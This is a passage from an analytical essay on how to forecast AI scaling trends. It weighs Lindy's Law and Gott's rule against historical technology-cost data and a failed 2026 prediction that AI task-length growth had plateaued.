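These curves don't add to the track record of the pretraining laws, because they measure something else, have ceilings that depend on the training recipe, and start from an already pretrained model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) points out that pretraining laws hold a model's later use fixed, while the laws for later training hold the starting model fixed. In its chess experiments, more pretraining kept helping models after reinforcement learning, at least when they could make many attempts. A forecast that combines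 the stages would need a law for how reinforcement learning's ceiling changes with more pretraining, which Khatri and colleagues list as future work.

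## How should one forecast a trend whose cause is poorly understood?

Nobody can calculate where the loss curve ends or when the next ability will appear. Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss extrapolation as baseless, while Scott Alexander assumes by default in Astral Codex Ten that a trend will continue for about as long as it already has, a rule he calls Lindy's Law.

The rule is reasonable for someone who knows nothing else. But for AI, its results depend heavily on what one counts and when one starts counting, and we know something about what could stop the trend.

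### Two derivations

Suppose we come across a trend at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has already passed, X, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If n years have passed, the trend will last n/X years in total. It lasts at least k more years if n/X is at least n + k, which means that X is at most n/(n + k). The probability of that is

$$P(\text{at least } k \text{ more}) = \frac{n}{n+k}.$$

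The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott first used this argument in 1969, when he visited the Berlin Wall, and published it in 1993. The wall was eight years old at the time of his visit, so the formula gave a 50% chance that it would stand for between 2.7 and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) connects the rule to a much older calculation by Laplace, which doesn't assume that we observe the trend at a random moment. Suppose the trend has the same chance p of ending each year, and every value of p is equally likely at the outset. The chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)^n, which averages 1/(n + 1) over all values of p. For n + k years, the average is 1/(n + k + 1). Dividing the second average by the first gives the chance that a trend that has lasted n years will last k more. This is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1), which is almost the same as Gott's formula when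 n is large. The trend doesn't become more durable with age in this model, but each year it survives is more evidence that p is low.

Alexander dates the scaling era from 2019, which made it seven years old, and calculates a 22% chance that it ends within two years. This is right, since the chance that it lasts longer is 7/9, or 78%. He also writes that we might expect it to continue for another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median. The mean is infinite because the probability of very long durations falls too slowly.

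A mean of seven years requires a different distribution, which raises the chance that the trend ends within two years to 40%. The table compares three distributions that Ord discusses, for a trend that has lasted seven years.

| Assumption | Chance of at least k more years | Ends within two years | Median remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trend's robustness drifts up and down at random | (n/(n + k))^(1/2) | 12% | 21 years |
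| The yearly risk is constant but unknown | n/(n + k) | 22% | 7 years |
| The yearly risk rises in proportion to age, at an unknown rate | (n/(n + k))² | 40% | 2.9 years |

The Lindy effect disappears if a trend's risk of ending rises exponentially with its age, as the risk of death does for older people. The risk could rise this way for the trend in AI spending, because developers need several times as much compute every year and may run short of money or electricity.

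Even if the middle row is right, the forecast is very imprecise. Gott usually quoted 95% intervals, which put the remaining lifetime between 1/39 of the present age and 39 times it. A seven-year-old trend would then last between about nine weeks and 273 more years.

### Years or orders of magnitude?

The formula works with units other than years. Ord's example is guessing how many houses a street has from the number on one randomly chosen house. For scaling laws, the obvious unit is an order of magnitude of compute. Kaplan and colleagues' runs covered about eight orders of magnitude, so the rule gives an 80% chance that the loss curve continues for at least two more and a 50% chance that it continues for at least eight more.

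Other ways of counting give very different answers. The table always applies the rule to the same event, a further hundredfold increase in compute without a break in the trend. When the unit is years, this increase takes 2.9 years, because compute grows fivefold a year.

| What one counts | So far | Still to come | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years since Banko and Brill's power law of 2001 | 25 | 2.9 | 90% |
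| Orders of magnitude in Kaplan and colleagues' runs | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| Years since 2019 | 7 | 2.9 | 71% |
| Orders of magnitude in Hoffmann and colleagues' nine budgets | 2.7 | 2 | 57% |
| Years since the first reasoning models | 2 | 2.9 | 41% |
| FLOP in the largest run | C | 99C | 1% |

The last row follows from the same rule, though it looks absurd. A hundredfold increase in compute is huge compared with the distance already covered if we measure in FLOP, but only a quarter of that distance if we measure in orders of magnitude. Knowing nothing about how many FLOP the trend will last for is different from knowing nothing about how many orders of magnitude it will last for, and we can't use the rule to determine which describes our situation.

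Orders of magnitude suit a power law better than raw FLOP because, under a power law, every tenfold increase has the same proportional effect. But the number of orders of magnitude depends on an arbitrary starting point. If Kaplan and colleagues had trained even smaller models and added two orders of magnitude at the bottom of their range, the estimated chance of the trend lasting two more at the top would have risen from 80% to 83%, even though those models would have cost almost nothing to train and provided very little evidence about large ones.

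Choosing a trend's start date is also hard. Alexander admits that 2019 is somewhat arbitrary. He also says that a trend's age should be counted from its last change, and AI's trends may have changed recently. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) finds that the length of tasks that AI agents can complete half the time has doubled every 196.5 days over the whole series, but every 130.8 days since 2023. Growth in Epoch AI's capabilities index also sped up two years ago, with the first reasoning models. If that was a change of trend, the median forecast is that the new rate will last only about two more years. The loss curve could be far older than the trend in abilities, so its age should be counted separately.

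### Do we see the trend at a random moment?

Alexander argues for the default with an example in which we walk past a geyser and read on a sign when it last erupted. If that was 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because we would have had to walk past at an extraordinary moment. If it was ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

In *Predicting future duration from present age*, the physicist Carlton Caves (2008) accepts that we usually aren't at a special moment but denies that Gott's rule follows. He points out that about half the people at a baseball game are in the first half of their lives, but a 60-year-old in the crowd doesn't have a 50% chance of reaching 120. The random-moment argument is correct for something whose age we don't know. Once we learn its age, the forecast depends on what we already believed about how long such things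 last, after excluding durations shorter than its current age.

Caves shows that Gott's rule requires a prior probability density proportional to 1/T² for a phenomenon's total duration T, which amounts to knowing no natural time scale for it. Gott had endorsed a version that starts from 1/T and then gives less weight to long durations, because we would be less likely to catch a long-lived phenomenon at exactly its present age. Caves replies that we are also more likely to find a long-lived phenomenon still in progress, and the two effects cancel.

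In 1999 Caves, who had collected the ages of 24 dogs, offered Gott a bet on each of the six that were over ten years old. He would bet $1,000, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. By Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of living that long. Gott declined, saying that his rule applied only to a dog chosen at random from the sample. By 2008 all six had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

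Gott's rule has done well when applied at a random moment. According to Ord, Gott made forecasts in 1993 for all 44 Broadway plays then running, and the 42 that had closed by 2016 all did so within his 95% intervals. However, the intervals were extremely wide, and he included every play running that day rather than selecting old or young ones. AI forecasts are not made at random moments, because people choose to forecast AI for its striking progress and argue most about a plateau when a new model disappoints them.

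We also know several of AI's natural time scales. The stock of public text, the wait for a grid connection and the size of the world economy limit how long compute can keep growing fivefold a year. The Lindy rule is therefore a poor guide to spending on compute, which we understand fairly well. It is easier to defend for the loss curve, because no theory has predicted where that trend will end. Ord writes that Gott's result depends on "knowing exactly nothing", and that other estimates may become more accurate as evidence comes in.

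### How did earlier trends end?

Both sides use the record for aircraft speed. Narayanan and Kapoor cite it as a trend that stopped in the 1970s, when demand shifted from speed to fuel efficiency. Alexander describes it as three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limits and something better replaced it. He thinks a smart engineer could have worked out that the last generation would reach its limit at about 3,500 km/h, and a smart economist could have worked out that no country would pay for the next one. If he is right, people could have foreseen the plateau, but only by studying engines and budgets rather than the trendline.

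The aircraft record also shows how the Lindy rule can go wrong. Powered flight began in 1903, and the present record dates from 1976. Someone who applied the rule every year would have predicted too early an end until about 1940 and too late an end after that. In 1976 they would have predicted that the trend would last another 73 years, when it had already ended. Ord shows that these errors balance for lifespans of any kind if someone makes a forecast at every age. The rule is well calibrated in that sense, but it can still be badly wrong about a particular trend at a particular time.

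Clock speeds stopped rising in the mid-2000s. Manufacturers decided to stop competing on speed, as Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise, but they did so largely because of a physical limit. For decades, engineers had been able to lower a transistor's voltage as they made it smaller, so that a chip of a given size needed about the same power even as it got faster. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, broke down when transistors became so small that they leaked too much current at low voltages. Faster chips then became too hot. The slowdown was hard to foresee from the chart of clock speeds, but engineers could measure the leakage growing from one generation of chips to the next.

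The number of transistors on a chip kept rising after clock speeds stalled. *The real cost of sequencing* describes Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistor counts, as the sum of many S-shaped curves, each produced by a different innovation. Chipmakers also used the law to plan their research, so the forecast was partly a target. A trend like this can continue long after each technology behind it has levelled off, but only if engineers keep finding new ones.

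Forecasters have also predicted plateaus that didn't come. Alexander shows that official forecasters repeatedly expected solar power deployment to level off, while it kept growing at the same rate. United Nations forecasters did much the same with falling birth rates. A trend can also speed up. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) finds a break around 2010, after which the cost of launching satellites fell faster as the amount launched increased.

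### What happens when nobody picks the examples?

Writers choose cases like these because they are memorable. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, reduced this selection bias by using every cost record they could find that met a few basic conditions, a total of 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of data each. They fitted six proposed laws to the data before a given past date, then compared the forecasts with what happened next.

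The two best-known laws, Moore's and Wright's, forecast about equally well. Under Moore's law in its general form, costs fall exponentially with time. Under Wright's law, they fall as a power law of cumulative production, which is the same kind of formula as a scaling law for loss. The two are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially. A formula that combined them fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it.

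*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from the two laws usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts. For AI, this means that forecasts based on years and forecasts based on orders of magnitude of compute will look equally good while compute grows steadily. The forecasts would diverge if spending slowed, but Nagy and colleagues' database has few technologies whose annual production fell significantly, so it provides little evidence about which would then work better.

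Nagy and colleagues also found that errors grow steadily with the length of the forecast. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that home solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of about a factor of two either way. Their forecast for 2030 was 2 cents, with an expected error of about a factor of five.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, explain why errors grow. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with a steady downward drift. If a forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the average squared error is proportional to

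$$\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}.$$

The first term comes from new shocks, which accumulate from year to year. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, and it becomes larger than the first when the forecast covers a longer period than the historical record.

If the trend is estimated from seven yearly changes, the typical forecast error would be 1.5 times the one-year error at two years, 3.5 times at seven years, and 6.1 times at 14 years. Because these errors are in logarithms, a typical one-year error of a factor of 1.15 would grow to a factor of 2.3 (1.15^6.1) at 14 years.

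Farmer and Lafond checked this with more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were larger than its simple version allows because changes in one year tended to persist into the next. Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. Some trends broke, but Farmer and Lafond conclude that the breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible. There is evidence that progress was slightly slower than forecast, but only at horizons beyond 11 years.

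A forecaster who knew only an industry's past costs could still make useful forecasts and estimate how wrong they might be, which is evidence that some extrapolation is justified. Using data up to 2013, Farmer and Lafond estimated only about a 5% chance that solar panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

The sample is still biased toward trends that continue. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, because they hadn't clearly improved over the whole period. A forecaster in the middle of the period couldn't have known which to drop. Nearly three quarters of the remaining technologies are chemicals, and many of those records come from a book published in 1972, the year before the first oil crisis, so they wouldn't show whether a trend broke when oil prices rose.

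Both studies also measure the cost of making something, whereas clock speeds and aircraft speeds measure performance that companies could stop pursuing. Neither study counts how often trends stop altogether, so we can't use them to test the Lindy rule directly. We also can't apply their error rates to the loss curve, because a model's loss depends on how that model was trained, and chance events that affected earlier models don't carry over to it.

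### A plateau predicted in February 2026

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) tests for a plateau by fitting an S-shaped curve to METR's data on task length for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. Such a curve grows fastest at its inflection point and slows down afterwards. METR had put that point far in the future, but the paper puts it at 6 June 2025, eight months before publication.

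Ge and colleagues' S-shaped curve had a smaller average squared error than METR's exponential, 27 compared with 340. But they measured errors in minutes, while METR had fitted its line to logarithms. In minutes, missing a three-hour result by half an hour adds far more to the squared error than a tenfold error on GPT-2, which could manage only very short tasks. The S-shaped curve therefore depended almost entirely on the last few models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

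The prediction failed almost immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the day the preprint came out, which *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), from the American think tank FAI, describes as "effectively debunking the paper in real time". An S-shaped curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. METR measured a time horizon of 214 minutes on its newer set of tasks for GPT-5, which was released two months after the supposed inflection, so the curve should have levelled off below about seven hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

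These numbers are uncertain because METR has few tasks that the newest models can't do. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the analysis lowered recent models' results by up to 20%, and that the choice of analysis matters more as fewer tasks remain difficult for the models. An error of that size is too small to make the single curve fit.

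Ge and colleagues' second model treats a language model's ability as the product of two S-shaped curves, one for the pretrained model and one for reasoning. They put the inflection point for pretraining in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. February's releases couldn't refute this forecast because it stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then falls behind. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so it can't properly test the later part of the forecast. Epoch AI's capabilities index had kept rising at its recent rate up to September 2026, which is evidence against a general plateau, but the index doesn't measure task length.

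The second model contains a better argument than the first. Ge and colleagues prove that several S-shaped curves multiplied together can look exponential until the last one passes its inflection point. On this view, anyone who extends METR's line is assuming another breakthrough as large as reasoning. Moore's law and aircraft speed also depended on a series of new technologies, which ran out much earlier for aircraft speed. Ge and colleagues say they aimed to offer a plausible alternative rather than a rigorous forecast. A later version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, has a firmer title but makes the same claim about the inflection.

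### Who has to prove what?

Alexander puts the burden of proof on people who claim that AI will never reach some alarming level of ability. If they have a model of what will stop it, they should present the model and explain where other forecasters went wrong. If they don't, they should explain why they aren't using Lindy's Law.

This demand is fair to make of someone who is sure that a plateau is close, because after seven years the rule gives only a 12.5% chance that the trend ends in the next year. It also applies to people who are sure that scaling will continue for a long time, since after eight orders of magnitude the rule gives only a 57% chance of six more.

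We also can't use the rule to predict whether AI will reach a given level unless we know how far away that level is. If an ability needs one more order of magnitude of compute, the chance that the curve lasts long enough is 89%. If it needs 20, the chance is 29%. We can't work out the right distance from scaling laws for loss. A sceptic could therefore fully accept Alexander's default and still doubt that scaling alone will lead to AGI.

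Even the default forecast depends on how we describe the trend. Alexander treats AI progress as one trend, with a 78% chance of lasting two more years. We could instead count the loss curve, the link from loss to abilities, and the growth of compute as three trends, each seven years old. If they could fail independently, the chance that all three last two more years would be 47%. Both calculations use the same historical facts, so neither side can rely much on a default of this kind.

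Caves thinks that watching a phenomenon as it develops is usually more useful than refining a prior. To learn from watching, people on both sides need to make claims specific enough to be proved wrong. Ge and colleagues were wrong about their single curve, but because they published an equation and a date, others could see the error within weeks.
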